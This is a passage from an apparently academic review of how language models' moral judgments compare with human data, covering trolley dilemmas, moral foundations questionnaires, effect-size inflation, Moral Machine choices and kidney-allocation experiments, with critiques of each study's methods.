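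The Noor story also fails the usual test for a means. If the residents didn't mind losing the park for a while, or never noticed, the renovation would improve it just as much. Their disappointment does nothing to bring about the improvement, although the text labels it a means. This may be one reason the human effect is so small. Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so they had it write each separately. If other items have the same flaw, people and models are partly agreeing about how to react to a label.

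### Approving more sacrifices is not the same as ignoring the distinction

Researchers often summarize a model's answers by how many sacrifices it approves, and call a model with a high number utilitarian, meaning that it favors whatever saves the most lives. An invented example shows what this number leaves out:

| | Approval when harm is a side effect | Approval when harm is a means | Average | Difference |
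|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | None |

On average, models A and B approve sacrifices equally often, and more often than people do. Model A's approval differs between kinds of harm as much as people's does, while model B's does not differ at all. To tell the models apart, a study needs matched cases and separate results for each kind of harm. It also needs cases that a model neither always approves nor always rejects, because no difference can appear if the model gives the same answer every time.

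In the largest of the recent comparisons, Engel and colleagues gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, with no moral guidance in the prompt, and collected 20,498 answers. The models chose to intervene 64% of the time, compared with an average of 52% for people. Engel and colleagues also calculated how much the models' approval changed with human approval from case to case. The slope was 0.327, whereas it would be about 1 if the models had responded as people do. Where human approval was 60 points lower, the models' approval was therefore only about 20 points lower on average.

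The models seem more willing to sacrifice people and seem to distinguish less between cases, but the slope is a poor measure of the means distinction. The human figures for 25 of the dilemmas come from Absurd Trolley Problems, a humorous website whose cases include lobsters, clones and a late Amazon package. Some of Mikhail's figures come from tiny groups: only two people judged the footbridge case, and neither approved. The random error this adds to the human rates pulls the slope toward zero. The calculation also lets each model have its own overall level but assumes the same slope for all three, so it can't show whether any of them is less sensitive than the others.

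In the switch case, GPT-4 always flipped the switch. In the footbridge case, it declined to choose in 50% of its answers and chose not to push in another 44%, which leaves about 6% for pushing. These results don't fit Engel and colleagues' description of GPT-4 as outright utilitarian, because a model that chose only by the number of lives saved would push the man as often as it flips the switch.

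GPT-4 also distinguished between the two cases when the prompt said that nobody may serve as a mere means and that lives must not be weighed against each other. It still always flipped the switch but never pushed the man. Engel and colleagues count the switch answers as resistance to the instruction, which did rule out weighing lives, but the answers in both cases match what the doctrine of double effect recommends. Given the same instruction, o3-mini treated the two cases alike, neither flipping the switch nor pushing the man.

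GPT-4's result in the transplant case should be set aside, although it would otherwise be strong evidence against any sensitivity to means. The model seems to have approved, almost every time, of killing a healthy patient to give five others transplants, but the vignette as printed ends by saying that if the model pulls the lever, the surgeon "will do nothing". If GPT-4 read that sentence literally, its answer spared the patient.

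The journal version adds newer models. According to its abstract, as reproduced in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to moral instructions, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias. So "utilitarian" doesn't describe language models in general. Claude could be closest to people in its level of approval, its ranking of the cases, or both.

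### How the treatment of refusals changes the answer

Even with only two cases, the size of the difference between them can depend on how a researcher treats evasive answers. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, about each case 1,000 times. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never answered yes to pushing. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, answered yes 99.2% of the time for the lever and 40.1% for pushing. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's advice became more utilitarian, and approval did rise in both cases.

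Whether o1-mini made less of the distinction is harder to say. It refused to answer the footbridge question a third of the time, probably because of restrictions on violent content, and both models sometimes talked around the question. The gap in approval between the two cases depends on whether these answers count:

| Answers included | GPT-4o: switch minus footbridge | o1-mini: switch minus footbridge |
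|---|---|---|
| All | 41.5 points | 59.1 points |
| All except outright refusals | 42.2 points | 39.4 points |
| Only yes and no | 57.5 points | 32.6 points |

o1-mini distinguished the cases more sharply than GPT-4o by the first count, but much less sharply by the last. No way of counting refusals is neutral, because a refusal to discuss pushing someone off a bridge might come from a content filter or be the closest thing the model has to a moral objection.

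The prompts also never described the dilemmas. They only stated that ChatGPT knew the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma and asked whether to pull the lever or push the person. The answers therefore depend on what each model had learned about these two famous examples, and the models may answer differently when given an unfamiliar story with the same structure.

### ChatGPT and Claude beside published human answers

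Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 12 scenarios, some classic and some less familiar, that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In one scenario with three options, 26.9% of people chose to push the man, 34% to flip the switch and 39.2% to do nothing. Both models chose to flip the switch. When the only options were pushing and doing nothing, neither model chose to push.

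A hospital scenario comes closer to the means distinction. A doctor can save five patients with the organs of a comatose patient, whose death is then a means, or by moving the five into intensive care, which leaves an elderly woman without a place and causes her death as a side effect. People and models rated each option from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). The human averages below follow from the published distributions:

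| | Taking the organs | Moving the five into intensive care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading in Persian | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| People reading in English | 4.3 | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Here the models' ratings differed much more between the options than people's did. The difference may reflect something other than whether harm was used as a means, since taking organs from a living patient is a notorious kind of medical wrongdoing and allocating beds is routine. Each model rated each option only once, so the stability of the ratings is unknown. Barabadi and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched version 3.5 in 70.6%.

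Agreement among models does not show that they judge as people do. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios, 15 of them variants of the trolley problem. Without extended reasoning, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was about what chance would produce. Madur used no human answers, so most people could reject a verdict that all five models gave.

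### Similar verdicts, different shifts

The difference between a model's level of approval and its sensitivity also matters outside trolley cases. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 dilemmas in which an action would break a moral rule. The new versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much more often a model chose to break the rule after each change. Averaged over the dilemmas, this is the same quantity as MoCa's AMCE, except that here the two versions of each story are matched.

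Nearly all of the 22 models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were 8.3 points for the benefits, 10.5 for the suffering and 12.2 for family. The models' shifts were similar in size, but most models responded most strongly to the benefits, which moved people least. How often a model broke rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how far it would shift.

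Sauter and Schirmer also compared the models with people dilemma by dilemma. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on 35%. But when the change to a dilemma involved benefits or suffering, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's (0.52 and 0.61) than GPT-4o mini's did (0.40 and 0.50). Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with half of the verdicts, but when the change involved family, its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.09.

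The low correlations may be due as much to noise in the survey as to the models. The survey covered 20 dilemmas in up to four versions, and each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, so each version got at most 33 answers if participants were split evenly. The margin of error on the human shift for a single dilemma is then about 24 points, at least twice the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate poorly with such noisy data. An experiment on means and side effects would face the same problem, because the human difference between Mikhail's two closest cases is only 14 points and took about 300 answers to detect.

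## Moral foundations questionnaires

Moral foundations questionnaires measure how much weight a person gives to different kinds of moral concern, and researchers have given them to many language models. The questionnaires are based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek developed to explain moral disagreement between liberals and conservatives. The theory holds that moral judgments come from a few basic sets of intuitions, called foundations. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity) hold groups together. Some versions add liberty.

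### The questionnaire, the vignettes and the human pattern

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is wrong, such as whether someone did something disgusting. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Two extra items are used to identify people who aren't paying attention. One asks about the moral relevance of being good at math, and the other about whether doing good is better than doing bad. The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve.

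The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, replace abstract statements with short cases, and people rate how wrong each one is. Each case is meant to violate only one foundation. For example, a girl violates authority by taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders, and an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

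Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, gave parts of the questionnaire to 2,212 Americans. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The average relevance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, were:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.00 | 3.78 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
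| Conservatives | 3.43 | 3.11 | 2.72 | 2.88 | 3.02 |
| Imagined typical liberal | 3.77 | 3.87 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.06 |
| Imagined typical conservative | 2.46 | 2.29 | 3.12 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

Liberals gave care and fairness much more weight than the other three foundations. Conservatives weighted the five foundations more evenly, though they also ranked care highest.

Psychologists dispute what these scores measure. In the theory of dyadic morality, harm is the only foundation. Other critics doubt that the questionnaire's items fall into the same five groups in every population. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, a study of the political differences, tests the objection that people's endorsement of a value depends on which political group it would benefit or constrain. A model could reproduce people's answers whichever side is right, but the dispute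 affects whether those answers should count as the model's values.

### Why early models looked conservative

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which have long since been superseded. They asked a model each question 50 times, took the most common answer, and calculated the five foundation scores. They compared a model with a group of people by adding up the differences between their five scores.

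Most of the models were closest to a conservative group. DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, was 1.23 points from conservatives in an anonymous online sample and 4.03 from liberals. Other cases were nearly ties, such as PaLM, which was 0.90 from South Korean conservatives and 0.93 from South Korean moderates. *AI Psychometrics* also reports that earlier language models emphasized loyalty, authority and purity more than politically moderate Americans did.

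These results are weaker evidence of conservative values than they seem, because conservatives' scores are more even across the foundations than liberals' scores. A respondent who answered 3 to every question without reading them would be only 0.96 points from the conservatives in the table above, but 3.41 from the liberals. DaVinci2's scores varied more than that, with fairness and care weighted most and authority least, but they were still more even than a liberal's. A model can produce that pattern by failing to distinguish between the questions.

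Asking a model directly about its politics was no more reliable. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* found that GPT-3.5 almost always selected the last option listed. It selected strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, and strongly liberal in 99.3% when the options were reversed.

### Lower weight on loyalty

Almeida and colleagues gave the 15 relevance items to their four models from 2023. The models' average answers to each item correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.86 for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, and at 0.57 for Gemini Pro. All four models gave less weight to loyalty than people did, and all but Llama 2 gave significantly less weight to purity. The models did not differ consistently from people on care, fairness or authority.

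A high correlation means only that the model and people ranked the items similarly. Claude 2.1's ratings still differed significantly from people's on 11 of the 15 items. Llama 2's differed on four, but the model gave only 23 valid answers, so the researchers could detect only large differences.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 always described themselves as politically moderate, and Gemini Pro gave a single answer in 42 of 47 valid runs. Almeida and colleagues reversed the order of the options, as the GPT-3.5 experiment had done, and found no effect. However, "moderate" was the fourth of seven options and stayed in the middle when the list was reversed, so this check could not have detected a preference for the middle option.

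*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) is the largest comparison of models with people on the vignettes. It covers 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated all 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with the averages from Clifford's nationally representative American sample.

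The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. If so, the low ratings may reflect a strong commitment to honesty rather than indifference to loyalty.

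Kirgis also found that, among almost every company's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human average, mostly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. The evidence is a plot that compresses the foundation scores into two dimensions, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The human ratings were about ten years old, and people's views may have changed since.

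Part of the trend might come from more decisive answers rather than different values. An average over many people rarely reaches either end of a scale, because a few dissenters pull it inward. Most of the models gave ratings of about 0 to vignettes that breached only social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, while the human average was higher. If newer models answer more decisively, they will move away from the human average even when they agree with the typical participant. Comparing each model with individual participants would show how much this matters.

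*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to six chatbots, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, five times each. Loyalty again got the lowest average rating (1.50) and fairness the highest (2.86). The study has no human ratings for comparison, so the loyalty vignettes may simply describe milder offenses. When the chatbots had to describe their politics in a sentence, 21 of the 30 answers were progressive and five were moderate. The self-descriptions were no longer uniformly moderate without a numbered scale and its obvious midpoint.

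### What a profile shows

A trait such as "valuing loyalty" may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person, a problem Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. A more basic requirement is that the model's answers depend on the content of the questions. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) used the questionnaire's two attention items to check this in six open models, which they also compared with 1,282 Norwegians. Three models failed the check. Some of these had average scores close to people's, but only because their answers were flat or near the middle of the scale.

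Andersen and Dichas also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the most relevance or agreement instead of the least. Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention check fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that it had been choosing numbers by their position. Only Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-14B passed with both scales, and reversing the scale roughly halved even their distance from the Norwegian average. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models' profiles also differed across six languages, with unusually high sanctity scores in Hindi, and does not treat the scores as direct evidence of a model's moral orientation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead examines whether the foundations appear in a model's internal activity.

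A group's average summarizes many different profiles and may not describe any of them, so even a model's stable profile is not equivalent to one. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) compare repeated runs of one model to asking the same participant repeatedly. In their 1,000 runs of the MFQ-2, GPT-3.5's answers varied far less than those of people from 19 populations.

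The grouping of the foundations is a claim about how people differ from one another. In the Norwegian sample, people who scored high on loyalty tended to score high on authority (a correlation of 0.67), while loyalty and fairness were only weakly related (0.30). Repeated runs of one model vary by chance, so correlations among them can't test that claim. Abdurahman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's runs produced a substantially different pattern of correlations from people's. Kirgis used different models as the respondents, which is closer to surveying different people. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were correlated across models, as they are in people, but care and fairness were not strongly related. The sample of 21 models is small, and the models are not independent because they come from only six companies.

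Andersen and Dichas measure how far a model's single profile is from the center of the human population with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's five scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the human averages, and $\Sigma$ records how much people's scores vary and which of them vary together. A difference counts for less if people often differ in the same way. With five foundations, the average $d^2$ of the human participants themselves is about 5. Averaged over both directions of the scale, Gemma 4's was 3.65 and Qwen3-14B's was 6.26. So Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than Norwegians typically are, although it scored about 6 points higher on care and on fairness, on scales from 6 to 36.

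### Are language models moral hypocrites?

People who say they value loyalty tend to judge disloyal acts more harshly. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same was true of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The paper defines hypocrisy as a conflict between the values a model endorses in the abstract and its judgments of concrete cases. In each run, the model answered the full Moral Foundations Questionnaire and rated 68 vignettes in the same conversation, with the questionnaire first in half of the runs. GPT-4 produced 189 valid runs and Claude 2.1 produced 158.

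The models' answers were reasonably consistent within each instrument. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items about the same foundation are more strongly correlated, averaged 0.81 for GPT-4 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 for people. Claude 2.1 scored lower on the questionnaire (0.46) but higher on the vignettes (0.91). The models' questionnaire scores only weakly predicted their vignette ratings, explaining less than 8% of the variation for most foundations and about 10% at most, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models behaved as hypocrites.

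That conclusion doesn't follow, because the respondents being compared were runs of the same model. Studies of humans test whether people who value loyalty more than others also condemn disloyalty more. Suppose one perfectly principled person filled in both instruments 100 times. The answers would vary a little through inattention or mood, and a slightly higher loyalty score on one occasion would not predict a slightly harsher judgment of disloyalty. The questionnaire would explain almost none of the variation in the judgments, even though the person was not a hypocrite.

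The alphas suggest that runs differed systematically within each instrument, perhaps because a model wrote its answers as one list and each number influenced the next. Those differences did not carry over to the second instrument, although the first set of answers was still in the conversation. So one run's questionnaire answers poorly predict its later judgments. A test of hypocrisy would have to compare a model's typical answers on the two instruments with those of other models or people. The evidence on loyalty suggests coherence, since GPT-4 gave it less weight than people did on the questionnaire and OpenAI's models rated violations of it as less wrong in the vignettes.

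### Personas and the political gradient

Researchers can try to reproduce differences between people by telling a model whom to imitate. When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal, its answers gave more weight to care and fairness, as liberals' answers do. When they told it that it was conservative, its answers were less like those of real conservatives than they had been with no instruction, largely because they gave fairness too little weight. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

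People hold the same caricature of conservatives. Participants in Graham and colleagues' study thought a typical conservative would rate fairness at 2.29, but real conservatives rated it at 3.11. Participants got the direction of every political difference right, but for most foundations they imagined a gap about twice as large as the real one. A model prompted to answer as a conservative may therefore reproduce what people believe about conservatives, which is presumably easier to learn from text than how conservatives answer questionnaires. The distortion may also extend to behavior. With the conservative prompt, DaVinci2 usually refused to donate to a children's charity, although Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which American conservatives donate more than liberals.

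Newer models can also exaggerate differences between groups. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona that valued care and fairness and another that valued loyalty, authority and purity. They added the difference between the personas' care and fairness scores to the difference between their loyalty, authority and purity scores. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4 and 21.9 for Qwen3-14B, compared with about 8 points between liberals and conservatives in the American sample when their averages are converted to the same scale. The comparison is a little unfair because the personas described the values themselves rather than a political group, but it shows how easily an instruction can produce a larger difference than the one between real groups.

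A more neutral persona, an adult Norwegian survey respondent from a welfare state, brought the three models that passed the ordinary attention check 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. Gemma 4's $d^2$ fell to 2.05. If Norwegians' scores are roughly normally distributed, about five in six Norwegians are further from the average than Gemma 4 was with this persona.

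## Effect sizes and spread of answers across many replications

A model can match or fail to match people by chance on a single vignette or questionnaire, so researchers have also compared models with people across dozens or hundreds of scenarios and experiments. These comparisons show whether the very large effect sizes and uniform answers in the chairman and flood studies are typical.

### A correlation of 0.95

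In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, with acts ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

Grizzard and colleagues replied with a preregistered study, in which they fixed their analysis plan in advance. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes the results. The researchers compared the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations with ratings from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The correlations were high again, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model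 used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 values.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. People and two models rate five acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral):

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating up a stranger | −3 | −0.5 | −4 |
| Yelling at a server | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Taking the stairs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
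| Lending a neighbor a ladder | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pulling a child out of a river | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Each of model A's ratings is half the human rating plus one, so the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, even though model A uses half as much of the scale and rates yelling at a server as neutral. Model B is more like the models that Grizzard and colleagues tested. It uses three different scores, and every one of its ratings is at least a point away from the human rating, but its ratings still correlate with the human ratings at 0.95. A correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height, so differences in level and range don't affect it.

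The number of different scores is weaker evidence than the differences in the ratings. Averages over many people are rarely exactly equal, whereas one person using a nine-point scale would also give at most nine different scores.

A high correlation over such varied acts is also weak evidence that a model reproduces most of the effects moral psychologists study. A model that rates assaults as worse than rescues will correlate strongly with people even if its ratings don't change with luck or omission, which have much smaller effects on people's ratings.

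Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested newer models on 144 scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4. Half of the scenarios were newly written. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages, at 0.97, but Qwen3-32B came closer to the human ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.57 compared with GPT-5's 1.00. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.75 points and 1 point. The averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points, so sampling noise probably explains little of either model's error.

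Overall, GPT-5 also did not rate acts significantly higher or lower than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may have overcome some of the problems Grizzard found, but this test could not detect the main one, rating good acts too high and bad acts too low, because those errors cancel out. Model B's ratings are off by 1.4 points on average, yet its mean rating is only 0.2 points above people's.

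### The "correct answer" effect

The Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 published psychology studies with new participants. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reran 14 of them on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six studies, the model gave the same answer to a crucial question in all or nearly all runs. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded as if a matter of opinion had one correct answer. The effect prevented them from calculating effect sizes for the trolley problem and Knobe's chairman, the two best-known moral experiments in the set.

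Of the eight studies they could analyze, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three. Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the same eight with people. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) varied enormously:

| Finding | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would pay a traffic fine, or contest it, overestimate how many others would do the same | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| A cheaper gift from an expensive category seems more generous than a dearer gift from a cheap one | 0.78 | 9.25 |
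| Students expect to be called on more if they have not prepared for class | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| People trust others less to save water after reading about "consumers" instead of "individuals" | 0.12 | 0.11 |

A replication rate is a crude summary of how closely a model resembles people. By the usual rule, a replication succeeds if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The gift study therefore counts as a success, even though GPT-3.5's effect was almost 12 times as large as people's. In the consumer study, GPT-3.5's effect was nearly identical to people's but just missed significance, so the study counts as a failure.

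### A replication of 156 experiments

In the largest set of reruns, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments came from five leading journals and included nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. The models sometimes gave identical answers across runs, so the team adapted the materials, added explanations and set constraints to simulate a varied population, and the published rates reflect these changes.

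| | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73–81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46–63% |
| Significant effects where the original study found none | 68–83% |

The first and last rows show that the models produced a significant effect about as often when people had shown none as when people had shown one. A significant result from a model is therefore little help in predicting whether people will show an effect. The direction of a model's effect is more informative, since it matched the human direction roughly 80% of the time. Some of the human experiments that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one.

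The models reproduced significantly fewer findings on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics, so the overall rate probably overstates how often they reproduce findings in moral psychology.

Cui and colleagues measured the size of effects with Fisher's Z, a transformation of the correlation $r$ between condition and answer:

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The models' effect sizes, measured as Fisher's Z, were about two to three times as large as people's. If an experiment on people gives an $r$ of 0.2, Cohen's d is about 0.4, assuming two groups of equal size. Doubling Z raises d to about 0.8, and tripling it raises d to about 1.3, so a small-to-moderate effect in people would look large in a model.

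### How narrowed spread inflates an effect

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, so a one-point difference gives a d of about 0.7 if the standard deviation is 1.4, but about 3.3 if it is 0.3. Both values are realistic. The typical human standard deviation in Dillion and colleagues' scenarios was between 1.3 and 1.4, and the models' blame ratings for Knobe's chairman had an average standard deviation of 0.30.

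The ratio of a model's effect size to people's has two parts:

$$\frac{d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{people}}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{model}}}{\Delta_{\text{people}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{people}}}{s_{\text{model}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in points and $s$ is the standard deviation. Applied to the new driverless-car scenario of Chu and colleagues, this gives:

| | Effect size relative to people's | Difference in points relative to people's | Spread of people's answers relative to the model's |
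|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Narrowed spread accounts for all of GPT-3.5's inflated effect size but only part of GPT-4's.

The narrower spread of models' answers also helps to explain why Cui and colleagues found significant effects where people had shown none. Suppose two conditions differ by a tenth of a point, with 200 answers in each. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, and the difference is not significant. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03, and the same difference is highly significant.

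A model can also give more virtuous answers than people, and comparing effect sizes may not reveal this. Wu and Dreher found all three differences in one experiment about a physician who either reports fraudulent billing or stays silent. The models and human participants rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales.

- **Larger differences in points.** Reporting the fraud raised people's ratings of the physician's character by 1.23 points. It raised GPT-4o's by 2.27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.21, but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.62.
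- **Less spread.** Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of responses gave the maximum rating on all three questions about the physician's sense of duty.
- **More virtuous answers.** People did not think that physicians who reported the fraud had a stronger wish to help others than those who stayed silent. All five models did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

Researchers could correct for the narrower spread of the models' answers by reporting differences in points, or by dividing them by the human standard deviation. With either correction, the models would still rate the whistleblower's motives more favorably than people do.

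### Uncompromising choices in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose who dies when a driverless car's brakes fail. The groups at risk differ in features such as number, age, sex and species. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 similar dilemmas and concluded that the models' preferences mostly matched people's but were more uncompromising. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the comparison to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the measure also used in MoCa. Here, the AMCE is the difference in how often the car spares each kind of character.

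| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People obeying the law over those breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Other preferences were weaker in models than in people, or reversed. GPT-4o favored the young over the old less than people did (0.2 compared with 0.5), and some Claude models preferred to save less fit people over fitter ones.

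When the answer is a choice between two options, less varied answers and a stronger preference are hard to distinguish. If 80% of people would save humans and 20% would save pets, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A respondent who always sides with the majority has an AMCE of 1. GPT-4 may therefore be no more uncompromising than a typical person, because the human figure averages over people who disagree.

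Oh and Demberg's more basic objection is that Takemoto's program did not balance how often each option, "Case 1" or "Case 2", favored the larger group. Choosing Case 1 meant favoring the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have an AMCE of about 0.5 for saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers changed, as did 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

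The objection affects some results more than others. A constant answer could produce an AMCE of at most about 0.5 for number or species, so it can't account for GPT-4's values above 0.9. With balanced options, Llama 3.1 70B was also most consistent about saving humans and larger groups. But in scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group was always in the same position, so a constant answer could produce an AMCE of 1 or −1. Ahmad and Takemoto, who generated their scenarios by the earlier method, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favoring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favoring pedestrians (0.7) after an update. The update may have changed only which label the model tended to choose.

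### Indecision about who gets a kidney

Most of these experiments give respondents no way to express doubt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reused studies in which people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times. Minority answers made up 17.3% of people's choices, but only 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's.

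A common objection to that comparison is that one model is not a population. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals or patients who used a model would consult a single system repeatedly, so the distribution of its answers matters in practice. This reply justifies the comparison as a test of what a deployed model would do, but it doesn't show that the model's uniformity is a psychological difference from people, since one person asked 60 times might answer just as uniformly.

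A further experiment is better evidence because it offered a third option, flipping a coin, which let a single person or model express indecision. People chose the coin flip fairly often, and the models chose it very rarely, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the others. The models remained decisive when the third option was instead that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the respondent needed more information.

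The models may be decisive without being overconfident. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. If so, people might flip the coin even when they have a clear preference, and a model with the same preference but no such reluctance would state that preference.

Other results suggest that the models weigh considerations differently from people. People generally gave age more weight than drinking habits, but sometimes preferred an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. The models agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, but often disagreed when people were divided.

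### Why the answers are narrow, extreme or virtuous

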